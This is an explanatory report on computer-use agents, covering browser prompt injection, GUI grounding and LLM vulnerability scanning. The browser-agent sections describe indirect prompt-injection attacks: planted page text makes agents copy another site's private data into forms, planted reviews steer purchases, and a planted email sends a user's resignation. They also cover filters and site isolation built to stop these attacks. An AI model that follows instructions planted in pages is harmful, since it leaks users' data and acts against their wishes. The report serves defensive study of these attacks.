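Running the model again gave the moving balloon more time to get away. Updating was much faster, but it relied on code written for each task, and it can't help when the agent should no longer take the action. For example, if the lamp now costs $55, the agent has to reconsider the purchase rather than find the button's new position.

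Waiting longer is simpler but slow. *WaitLens* (2026) reports that testing agents at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, waited 20 seconds after every action for pages to load. Over 20 steps, that adds almost seven minutes. Waiting longer also doesn't help when the page changes while the model is computing its next action.

Checking the result can catch errors that earlier checks missed. After buying the lamp, the agent should open the order and compare the item, address and total with the request. Its own report of success isn't enough. On the 11 desktop tasks that failed in every run, with and without NightWatch, the agent usually ended the task itself with a wrong result. The shop's order record is better evidence, but if it shows a mistake, the customer may already have to request a refund.

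An agent can avoid problems with layout and moving buttons by sending requests directly to the shop through the site's programming interface. It could send the lamp's product number and a $50 limit, and the shop's server could check the total at purchase. But many sites don't offer such an interface for purchases, and an agent can still send the wrong product number. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent that could run code and call such interfaces produced a correct result only 41.8% of the time, although its developers had reported 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified. Some of its errors didn't appear in the screen recordings, so developers also need a log of the requests it sends.

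The customer still needs a preview before any action that is hard to undo, and it should show the order the shop is about to process, not the agent's own summary. Vardanyan recommends using code to block clicks on buttons with labels such as "delete" or "refund" until the user confirms. This rule can miss an unlabelled icon or a click sent only as coordinates, so a shop that controls its own server should also require confirmation there.

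## Browser agents that obey the page instead of the user

A browser agent can read a page correctly, click in the right place and still harm its user if it follows instructions that somebody else wrote on the page. This is indirect prompt injection, which works here, as in email, because the model processes commands and data in the same calculation.

The web gives attackers some extra advantages. To plant text in an inbox, an attacker needs an address, but anybody can publish a web page or leave a review on a site the user trusts. A page's code can also contain text that the browser never displays, which an agent reading the code receives but a user watching the screen can't see. And the agent often works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank, so it can open pages that the attacker can't.

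### The rule that keeps websites apart

People can visit hostile websites fairly safely, largely because of the same-origin policy, which according to the University of Washington dates from 1995. Most pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. The policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. Two pages have the same origin only if their addresses have the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). A shop's basket and order pages normally share an origin, but the shop and the customer's bank don't.

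The rule also applies when one page contains another. Many sites show advertisements or maps in frames, which display pages from other sites. An advertisement in a frame may appear beside somebody's email, but its scripts can't read the email.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people. A customer can copy an order number from an email and paste it into a shop's form, because the browser treats the paste as intentional. An agent acting for the customer can also read the email, keep the text in its conversation history and type it into another page. If an attacker planted text on that page to make the agent do this, the attacker obtains data that no script on the page could have read. In 2025, Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* described such an attack on a rival browser, Perplexity's Comet, and called the policy "effectively useless" against it.

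### Seven products tested

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how well seven products that add an agent to a browser still kept sites apart. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 with the latest versions then available. The main test page said that an imaginary Alice liked cats, and a frame from another site said that she liked horses. An agent that mentioned horses had read the frame. When an agent didn't do what a test asked, the researchers tried at least three more times in new conversations.

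| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Only after switching to Agent Mode |
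| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content and send it somewhere. The first four agents in the table can do both, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode. When they asked Atlas to summarize a page, text on the page led it to copy the contents of another site's frame into a form, which sent them to the researchers' server. The theft also worked in reverse, with a frame taking content from the page around it. This is more worrying, because frames from other sites rarely contain secrets now, while many private pages carry advertisements.

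In Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found only the preconditions for an attack. All three refused to follow simple instructions on a test page, even though the user had asked them to take any actions the page specified. Their safety therefore depends on the model continuing to refuse, and a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Claude for Chrome has particularly broad access because it can run its own scripts on any page. In one demonstration it changed another site's page, but only after the user confirmed. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the screen showed as dots.

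The tests don't always show whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to do it. Firefox sends its agent only the main page's text, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, so no text planted by an attacker could make that agent read a frame. In its ordinary mode, Atlas sometimes included frames in early trials but ignored them later. This suggests the model had learned to leave them out, and an attacker may be able to reverse that behaviour.

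An agent's memory can carry false information between sites without any planted instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed the animals Alice liked, using several pages the researchers had visited earlier. If one of those pages had been hostile, its claims could have ended up in the list too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank site that lists a false phone number. The agent might identify the site as fake during the visit, but later give the user the number after losing track of its source.

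Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, while Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. Microsoft, which makes Edge, funded part of the research through gifts. The paper recommends avoiding these browsers for now, but the researchers' public guide only advises caution and describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

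### Leaks with and without an attacker

OpenAI's objection was partly valid, because the planted text in the Atlas demonstration was a simplified attack. A later paper, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), largely answers it with tests of complete attacks on five agentic browsers, including Comet and Atlas. In each run, the agent first did an ordinary task on an imitation of a site with private data, such as a bank or a pharmacy. The user then asked it to do something harmless, such as post a comment, on another site where the attacker had planted text.

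Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on forms, where the attacker could control the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post issues or comments. The researchers counted only exact copies of the targeted data, so any partial leaks would add to these totals.

They also found a leak that can happen without an attacker. A user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains a frame with private data from another site, and to put the summary in a text box on the same page. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, copied the private data into the box in every run. It didn't leak anything when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text. Developers should therefore test ordinary summaries of pages with frames as well as attacks.

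### Attacks that resemble the user's request

Even on a single shopping site, a planted review can change what the agent buys. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks in a working imitation of an online shop. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could change only what real reviewers and sellers control, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The study tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 runs total. Indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7% to 68.6% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

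One attack tries to make the agent buy something, and the researchers varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. A task is disrupted when the agent no longer properly does what the user asked.

| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a particular product of the kind the user wanted | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
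| Buy a product of another kind | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Do something other than buy | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

A customer who asks for a lamp and receives one may never find out that a planted review influenced the choice. Checking that the agent finished the task wouldn't reveal the attack either. A filter may have trouble telling planted reviews from honest ones, because honest reviewers also tell shoppers which lamp to buy.

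More capable agents could be more exposed to these attacks. The closest version of the attack succeeded against BrowserUse in 70.8% of runs that started from the shop's home page and 97.2% of runs that started at the planted text. In the longer runs from the home page, BrowserUse sometimes failed before it reached the attack. An agent that navigates the shop more reliably will therefore encounter more planted text, although a newer model may also be better at ignoring it. StakeBench tested no added defences, and both of its models date from 2025.

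Pictures can also mislead an agent. In a small test with three sizes of Diet Pepsi pack, the researchers added false promotional claims to the photograph of the 15-pack. Agents chose that pack in 10% of runs before the change and 77% after it. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, they chose it in 23% of runs.

### Filtering pages before the agent reads them

An input filter can check each page before the agent reads it. To build one, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (*BrowseSafe*, 2025) created 14,719 sample pages using text and page structures that a working browser agent had encountered. They planted attacks in some of the pages, either in hidden parts of the code or in visible text rewritten to fit the page's subject.

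Ordinary pages also contain hidden form fields, programmers' comments and text for screen readers. A filter trained on simple examples may learn to treat all such material as an attack. The researchers therefore added harmless material of this kind, which they call distractors, to both the safe and the malicious pages. Across more than 20 models, accuracy averaged 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three, with safe and malicious pages weighted equally.

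The models were better at finding attacks in hidden code than in visible text, especially text in footers and tables. Hiding an instruction from the user may therefore make it easier for a filter to find. Accuracy was also higher for blunt commands (84.9%) than for requests disguised as normal content (74.6%).

The researchers trained their own filter, also called BrowseSafe, on 11,039 of the pages and tested it on the other 3,680. They compared it with models that had not been trained on these pages.

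| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning setting | 93.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 99.4% | 66.4% |
| PromptGuard-2 86M | 98.3% | 22.1% |

PromptGuard-2 rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses more than three-quarters of the attacks. BrowseSafe took less than a second per page, whereas Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, which is too slow to check every page. The researchers expect most of the other models to do at least as well as BrowseSafe after the same training.

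BrowseSafe still missed 16% of the attacks, and it did worse when they were placed in parts of a page that its training hadn't covered. Its F1 score was 0.905 in the standard test and 0.935 on websites absent from its training, but 0.788 on types of placement left out of its training, such as table cells. An attacker can look for such placements. BrowseSafe also checks only text, so it would miss the altered Pepsi photograph.

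False alarms would be a bigger problem on the real web than the precision figure suggests. The published results imply that BrowseSafe flags about 1.7% of safe pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. Each false alarm interrupts the task, because the system replaces the flagged content with a notice telling the agent to change course.

### The dispute over a solution

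OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI had trained a model to find attacks on Atlas. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains Atlas to resist attacks like the ones it finds, but expects attackers to keep adapting.

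The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful. It reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Anthropic's Opus 5 with two extra layers of protection. The two positions are compatible, because a system can stop every attack in a test and still be vulnerable to one nobody has tried. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

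Real attackers also choose their attacks deliberately. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (Cohen, 2025) found that AI browsers usually blocked simple attacks, but when a program kept changing the attacks in response to the results, 58% to 74% succeeded by the tenth round. In June 2026, the security company LayerX reported that six AI browsing tools, including Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome, all revealed login details when a page presented the theft as part of a game. TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* reported that only OpenAI had a working fix.

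Reducing the success rate of attacks on an agent from one in two to one in a thousand means far fewer people will lose data. But attackers can reach many agents at once. At that rate, a planted comment that a million agents read will still compromise about a thousand of them. David C's advice for inbox assistants, to limit what a successful attack can do, therefore applies to browser agents too.

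### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Such a guardrail helps more against some attacks than others. Suppose a customer sends an agent to buy a lamp. One planted review steers the agent towards an overpriced lamp, and another contains an instruction to copy something from the customer's email into a public comment.

| Guardrail | Overpriced lamp | Copying from email |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Doesn't help | Prevents the agent from opening the email |
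| Permission for the shop's site only | Doesn't help | Prevents the agent from opening the email |
| Isolation between sites | Doesn't help | Blocks the copying or asks the customer first |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | Helps if the customer checks the product and price | Helps if the customer can see what the agent is sending and where |

Fortune (2025) reported that in Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's account credentials. This protects the user's accounts even if the page misleads the model, so it is a sensible default for tasks that don't need an account, such as comparing lamps. For tasks that do, such as finding an old order, OpenAI suggests signing in only to the sites the agent needs. Neither approach protects private information that the user has typed into the conversation.

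Per-site permissions let the agent use some accounts but not others. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which gives each task one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task. It never receives text from web pages, so an attacker can't influence it directly. The first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent may click and type, which may explain why Gemini still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later.

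Chrome also has a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page's text. It could well stop an agent that tried to open the customer's email while shopping. It would probably have more trouble with the attacks that worked best in StakeBench, since buying a lamp is what the customer asked for.

With isolation between sites, the agent can read several sites, but the browser controls what it carries from one to another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents in this way. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard:

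1. When the agent reads something, SOPGuard labels it with the page's origin.
2. Anything the agent writes using that material gets the same label.
3. If the agent tries to enter labelled text on a page with a different origin, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user.

SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in the researchers' benchmark and increased running time by 2% to 6%. But *SPIDES* (2026) points out that SOPGuard doesn't stop leaks within one site. In webmail, for example, private emails and a stranger's message share an origin, so text planted in the message could still make the agent forward the emails to the stranger. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest exploring a separate agent for each site. That would make tasks that span sites harder, such as copying a recipe's ingredients into a supermarket order.

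User confirmation is the only one of these guardrails that might catch the overpriced lamp. Chrome asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase. It checks banking and medical sites against a fixed list, so planted text can't make it skip the question. For other sensitive actions, it relies partly on models to recognise when to ask, and these can make mistakes.

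Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings, and that frequent permission requests make them less careful. SOPGuard relies on users to read its requests, so a user who approves a transfer without reading can let data leak. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab has developed a model that predicts users' permission decisions, which could let software ask less often. But if the model is wrong, the software could approve a transfer that the user would have refused.

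Ordinary code should write the confirmation question, using the text the agent is about to send and the name of the site that will receive it. If the agent writes the question, planted text could influence the wording.

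## Pointing at things on a screen

A user who points at something doesn't have to describe it, but the pointer supplies only a position, and the software has to work out which object the user means. A model that operates a computer has to do the reverse and find the position that matches a description, such as "the save button". This task is called grounding.

### From demonstration to laptop

The experimental pointer that Baranes and Marchant presented for Google DeepMind on 12 May 2026 follows four design principles:

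- "Maintain the flow": the pointer works in whatever program is open. A user can point at a PDF and ask for a summary to paste into an email.
- "Show and tell": the software captures what surrounds the pointer.
- "Embrace the power of 'This' and 'That'": the user can say "fix this" or "move that here".
- "Turn pixels into actionable entities": the model recognises places, dates and objects in a picture, so a photo of a scribbled note can become a to-do list.

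According to the announcement, the system can identify precisely what the user is pointing at, whether a single word, a paragraph, some code or part of a picture. The announcement supports this with demonstrations, some in shortened videos, but gives no error rates.

Google added pointing to Gemini in its Chrome browser on the same day, letting users, for example, select several products on a page and ask for a comparison. A version called Magic Pointer followed on Googlebooks, a new line of laptops with their own operating system. *Magic Pointer app listing offers an early look at Gemini on Googlebooks* (Bonggolto, 2026) described a July demonstration in which selecting something on the screen brought up suggestions such as an image search or shopping ideas. Priday (2026) tried five models before their release at the start of October and wrote about them in *I spent two hours with Googlebooks*.

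Early reports focus more on the laptops than on how well Magic Pointer interprets what people mean. Li (2026), in *Googlebook OS review*, called the system a "rough first take" after using it for more than a week. Schoon (2026), in *The first thing you should do on Googlebook is fix the trackpad*, complained about ordinary pointing. Neither comment measures how often Magic Pointer picks the wrong object.

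Combining pointing with speech goes back at least to 1980, when Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system called "Put-That-There". The user wore a position sensor on one wrist and sat in front of a wall-sized screen. The user could move a coloured shape by pointing at it and then at an empty spot while saying "put that there". Bolt's program had drawn the shapes itself, so it had a record of where each one was. On a modern screen, the pointer may be over a word, a table cell, a table, a document and a window at once.

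### One cell and the words "delete this"

Suppose a clerk at the shop has a spreadsheet with one order per row. The pointer is over "Thursday", in the delivery column of order 123, and the clerk says "delete this".

| What "this" could mean | Result | Would the clerk notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The word | Order 123 has no delivery day | Probably, because the cell is blank |
| The cell | The days below may move up, so later orders get the wrong day | Perhaps not, because nearly every row still has a day |
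| The row | Order 123 disappears | Perhaps not, if the sheet is long |
| The column | Every order loses its delivery day | Yes |
| The whole table | All the orders disappear | Yes |

A less visible error can do more harm than a large deletion. A clerk who sees an empty screen will undo the command at once, but may not notice that delivery days have shifted until customers complain.

The rest of the request can help identify the target. "Sort this" can hardly refer to a single cell, and "translate this" probably refers to text, but "delete this" could apply to everything in the table above. If the clerk has just marked order 123 as cancelled, the row is more likely to be the target, but this is still a guess. As with an ambiguous delivery date, the model should be quicker to ask when a wrong guess would do serious damage.

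### A pointer that moves, or just sits there

People may move the pointer while they speak. If it moves at a steady speed, the error in its position is the speed multiplied by the delay between the spoken word and the reading. Suppose the clerk's pointer is moving down the sheet at 100 pixels a second, each row is 25 pixels high, and the software reads the position half a second after the clerk says "this". The pointer will have moved 50 pixels, so the software will choose an order two rows too low.

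To avoid this, the software can keep a short record of what was under the pointer and look up the moment when the clerk said "this". It should record the object as well as the coordinates, because the sheet may scroll in the meantime. The speech recogniser must also timestamp each word, and some don't. Even accurate timing won't always be enough, since a person may already be moving towards the next item while naming the last one. "Move that here" needs positions from two different moments, so a single screenshot taken at the end would show where the pointer finished but not what the user wanted to move.

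A pointer also has a position when nobody is asking for anything. *Here's what Magic Pointer processes on your Googlebook* (Keverenge, 2026) reports an interview with Alexander Kuscher, who leads Google's laptop and tablet products. Kuscher said an internal test found that some employees moved their cursors about a mile in a working day, which helped convince the team that the pointer was a useful sign of attention. But the distance alone can't show whether those employees were looking at what was under the cursor or wanted help with it.

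Google's Magic Pointer stays inactive until the user triggers it by wiggling the cursor. People also wiggle a cursor to find it on a large screen, and a hand tremor might produce a similar movement. Before the launch, Android Authority found text in the app describing options to adjust the wiggle's sensitivity or turn the gesture off, and a keyboard shortcut that does the same job as the wiggle. An accidental wiggle should do less harm than a smart speaker that wakes by mistake, because the user still has to select something and ask for an action.

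### What the selection includes

Once the user activates Magic Pointer, the laptop itself identifies and highlights the emails, images and blocks of text on the screen. Keverenge reports that the laptop sends content to Google's cloud only after the user selects something and asks Gemini to act on it. This protects the rest of the screen as long as the selection is no larger than the user intended. If a clerk wants to ask about a delivery day but the software selects the whole row, the customer's name and address may go to the cloud too. The answer could still be correct, so the clerk might never realise what the laptop had sent.

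The selected content may also be hostile. Kuscher's example was asking Gemini whether an email is spam, but the email could contain an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction for AI systems to call it genuine. A user who points at the email is asking the model to examine it, not to follow its author's instructions. The developer can limit the damage by running the spam check without access to tools, so that a misled model might give a wrong answer but can't forward the user's messages.

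### Coordinates for things that don't exist

When a model has to find an item on a screen from a description, it may choose a similar-looking item or return a location for something that isn't there. *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues) introduces GUI-HalluBench, a test that measures both errors with 2,000 cases from phone, web and desktop screens, half in English and half in Chinese. In about 40% of cases, the screen contains the target and something easy to confuse with it, such as a table tennis icon near the tennis icon. In the rest, the target is absent. For example, the model has to look for a bus ticket icon on a screen that doesn't have one.

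Language models proposed the cases, and people selected and corrected them. Three more reviewers then had to agree on each case. The researchers tested 14 models, and these are some of the English results.

| Model | Found the target despite a lookalike | Rejected an absent target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | 50.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 67.8% |
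| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| JEDI-7B | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| SeeClick-9.6B | 38.3% | 25.1% |

JEDI, a model trained for grounding, was much better than GPT-4o at choosing between similar items, but it gave locations for more than half of the items that weren't on the screen. One likely reason is that grounding training usually pairs every description with a real target, so a model gets little practice at reporting that a target is missing. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

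The wording of the test probably made the problem look worse. The prompt allowed models to output only four coordinates, but the scoring required an explicit statement that the target was missing. A model that followed the prompt exactly would have rejected none of the absent targets. The results therefore partly measure whether a model will break a formatting rule when the request makes no sense. Still, a developer whose program accepts only coordinates creates the same conflict.

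Asking models to list everything on the screen before answering helped a little. On English screens, the share of absent targets that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected rose from 67.8% to 68.5%, and its accuracy with lookalikes rose from 62.2% to 65.3%. Extra training that included 10,000 screens with such cases helped more, raising the two figures to 74.3% and 69.1%, but the model still failed to reject about a quarter of the absent targets.

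### One button described seventeen ways

People can describe the same button by its name, its appearance or its surroundings. In a word processor, "the Pictures icon", "the icon between Table and Online Pictures" and "Pictures, in the Illustrations section" may all refer to the same button. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the right element whichever description they are given. They chose one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots, favouring elements that were easy to confuse with others, and had GPT-4.1 write and check descriptions. After human review, they had 1,712, about 17 per element.

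The 12 models missed the element for 13.5% to 77.4% of descriptions. The results also differed from those on ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used grounding test.

| Model | Missed the element | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 13.5% | 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 61.6% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 47.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 39.5% |

A developer who relied on ScreenSpot-Pro would rank Jedi slightly above Operator, although Jedi missed nearly six times as often when the descriptions varied.

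Jandial and colleagues also measured how far apart a model's clicks were when it received different descriptions of the same element. They divided the distances by the element's diagonal to make large and small buttons comparable. For Operator, the click furthest from the mean position was 1.3 diagonals away, averaged over the screenshots. This measure is useful only alongside the miss rate, because a model that always clicked the same wrong button would be perfectly consistent.

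Spelling mistakes, synonyms and rephrasing caused much less trouble. Miss rates ranged from 1.3% to 14.0% when the researchers made these changes to the clearest descriptions. Models did worse with descriptions that relied only on position, such as an icon "between" two others. They also did worse when the program was in a smaller window over a desktop background, which raised Operator's miss rate from 13.5% to 33.1%. An agent may therefore do better if it maximises the window first and refers to buttons by name where it can.

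The study also used a program that searches for descriptions a particular model gets wrong. Of the valid descriptions that UGround-V1-7B got wrong, UI-TARS also got about 34% wrong and Operator got 12.5% wrong. Developers would need to run such a search on the model they plan to use, since another model's failures only partly predict its own.

### How sure the model is of its coordinates

Some wrong clicks land just beside the right button, and others land on something else entirely. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of uncertainty that would distinguish the two. The small model ShowUI-2B clicked the right target in 75.9% of cases on the ScreenSpot test. It clicked on the target or within a relative distance of 0.05 of it in 84.5% of cases, so about a third of its errors were near misses.

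The models in this study write a coordinate such as 0.71 as text. The first digit after the decimal point largely determines the position, and the model scores each digit from 0 to 9 before choosing one. If 7 scores highest, 6 and 8 should also score fairly high, because they represent nearby positions. The researchers' Peak Sharpness Score is meant to be high when one digit stands out and the scores fall smoothly on both sides.

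They calculate the average slope on each side of the highest score, weight it by the number of steps on that side, and multiply the result by the highest score and a constant. If the highest score is m, the scores for digits 0 and 9 are v₀ and v₉, and the chosen digit is neither 0 nor 9, their formula simplifies to:

Peak Sharpness Score = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

The scores of all the other digits cancel out. A model that gives similar scores to 6 and 7 can therefore get the same result as one that gives similar scores to 2 and 7, although 6 and 7 are neighbouring places on the screen and 2 and 7 are far apart. The formula measures how strongly the scores favour one digit, but not how smoothly they fall away from it.

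| Model | Average score, correct click | Near miss | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

For the first two models, a low score is some evidence that the click is aimed at the wrong thing. But the standard deviations were between 0.24 and 0.33, so the groups overlap heavily, and a threshold that stopped most wrong clicks would also stop many correct ones. Scores for near misses didn't differ significantly from those for correct clicks, apparently because the model had identified the right button and scored slightly wrong coordinates just as highly. These scores, like Whisper's internal state, may not be available to developers who use a hosted model.

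### Zooming in and correcting the aim

Cropping the screenshot around the model's first answer and running the model again can help with near misses. When Tao and colleagues did this, keeping 80% of the width and height, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.0% for ShowUI-2B and from 47.7% to 53.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B. UGround-V1-2B improved slightly overall, but its accuracy on phone icons fell from 72.0% to 66.4%.

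Jandial and colleagues found no clear benefit from zooming in. When they cropped much closer, to the element and its immediate neighbours, eight of the 12 models missed more often. UI-TARS's miss rate rose from 20.6% to 33.2%. A tight crop makes an icon easier to see, but it doesn't help a model that misunderstands "to the left of", and it may remove a landmark that the description mentions. A developer could let the model choose the target from the full screen and use the enlarged view only to adjust the position.

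Another approach shows the model where its first attempt landed. *See, Point, Refine*, by Mittal, Mittal and colleagues, tested this in programming software, where targets can be tiny. GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen models clicked more precisely and completed more tasks with repeated correction than with a single attempt. The software running the model can move the cursor, take a new screenshot and let the model adjust its aim before clicking. A trial click would be riskier, because the wrong button might send a message.

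### Showing the target before acting

When the clerk says "delete this", the software can outline the row it has selected and show a button labelled "Delete order 123". Both the outline and the label should come from the record that the command will change. If the software outlines one row and then looks up the pointer's position again, it may delete a different row. A clerk who can't see the screen needs to hear which order is selected and what the button will do.

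If the outline is wrong, the clerk should be able to correct it without starting again. One key could extend the selection from the word to the cell, and then to either the row or the column, so the software should offer both. For deletion, it makes sense to start with the word and leave the cell in place, because deleting too little is usually easy to fix. For a harmless request such as "explain this", starting with the whole row could save the clerk a step, as long as the row contains nothing private.

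Checking an outline around the chosen object before it is deleted takes the user very little time, so the software could show one even when the model's confidence seems high. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software chooses the wrong object in 20 of 100 deletions and clerks notice 90% of the wrong outlines. Two wrong deletions remain, or one if clerks discover and undo half of them. In practice, clerks may undo fewer, because a clerk too distracted to notice the outline may not notice the missing row either.

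Highlighting helps less when an agent works alone, since nobody may be watching. Ordinary code can instead compare the name of the element at the chosen coordinates with the name of the intended target. If the target is "Save" and the coordinates point to "Share", the code can block the click. This check fails for icons without names, and it can't distinguish between two buttons both called "Submit".

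The agent must also be allowed to report that it can't find the target. A program could accept either coordinates or the answer "not found", and respond to "not found" by scrolling or asking the user, since the target may be further down the page. Developers should test this on screens with and without the target, because a model that always answered "not found" would correctly reject every absent item in GUI-HalluBench but never find a real one.

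Undo protects against mistakes that get past the other checks, but only if the program can restore everything the command changed. Restoring order 123 in the spreadsheet won't recall a cancellation email that the deletion triggered, so the shop should delay the email until the undo period ends. An agent's stray click can be harder to reverse, because the user may not know which button it pressed. The software should record the name of the element under each click and save a screenshot from just before it.

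## Code analysis and the problem of false alarms

A model that reviews source code can flag hundreds of functions in one run, whereas a browser agent makes its mistakes one click at a time. Code, like typed text, reaches the model almost intact. False alarms are a problem because nearly all of the code is safe, and whether a line is dangerous often depends on other lines the model hasn't read.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as cancelling another customer's order. Developers have long searched for vulnerabilities with static analysers, which examine code without running it and traditionally follow hand-written rules. Newer tools use language models, either inside a fixed procedure or as general coding agents that search the files and run commands.

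### When most of the code is safe

Suppose the shop's software has 10,000 functions, of which 1% are vulnerable. A scanner finds 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. If b is the share of functions that are vulnerable, r is the recall and f is the share of safe functions that the scanner flags, then:

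share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 17%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. If only one function in 1,000 were vulnerable, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real.

The scanner's 495 false alarms all go to the same few developers, who have to work out why each one is harmless, whereas a wrong answer in a chat usually affects one reader once. In the study described below, people spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes on each. At that rate, the false alarms would take the shop's developers more than 200 hours, and the next version of the code could produce another batch. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues warn in *ZeroFalse* (2025) that developers who see mostly false alarms also start to ignore real ones.

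### Eleven tools and 265 known flaws

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four traditional analysers, five research systems that use a language model inside a fixed procedure, and two general agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first test used C, C++ and Java projects with 265 known vulnerabilities of eight kinds, including memory that a program never releases and file names that let a visitor open files outside the permitted folder. Most of the tools handle only some of these kinds, so the totals below differ. The results for the research systems come from versions that also used GPT-5.4.

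| Tool | Type | Known flaws found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General agent | 192 of 265 | 72% |
| Codex | General agent | 165 of 265 | 62% |
| INFERROI | Research system | 33 of 50 | 66% |
| IRIS | Research system | 33 of 105 | 31% |
| LLMDFA | Research system | 1 of 39 | 3% |
| RepoAudit | Research system | 2 of 110 | 2% |
| KNighter | Research system | 0 of 110 | 0% |
| SpotBugs | Traditional | 23 of 155 | 15% |
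| CodeQL | Traditional | 37 of 265 | 14% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 7 of 215 | 3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional | 0 of 110 | 0% |

Codex found 66 of 110 flaws in C and C++ code, while RepoAudit found two of them using the same model. The procedure around the model therefore made a large difference. RepoAudit started from a short fixed list of functions that allocate and release memory, but Codex could search a project for others.

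All 265 flaws were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The researchers found no sign in the session logs that the agents relied on published descriptions or fixes, but the agents could still have done so.

### Warnings from live projects

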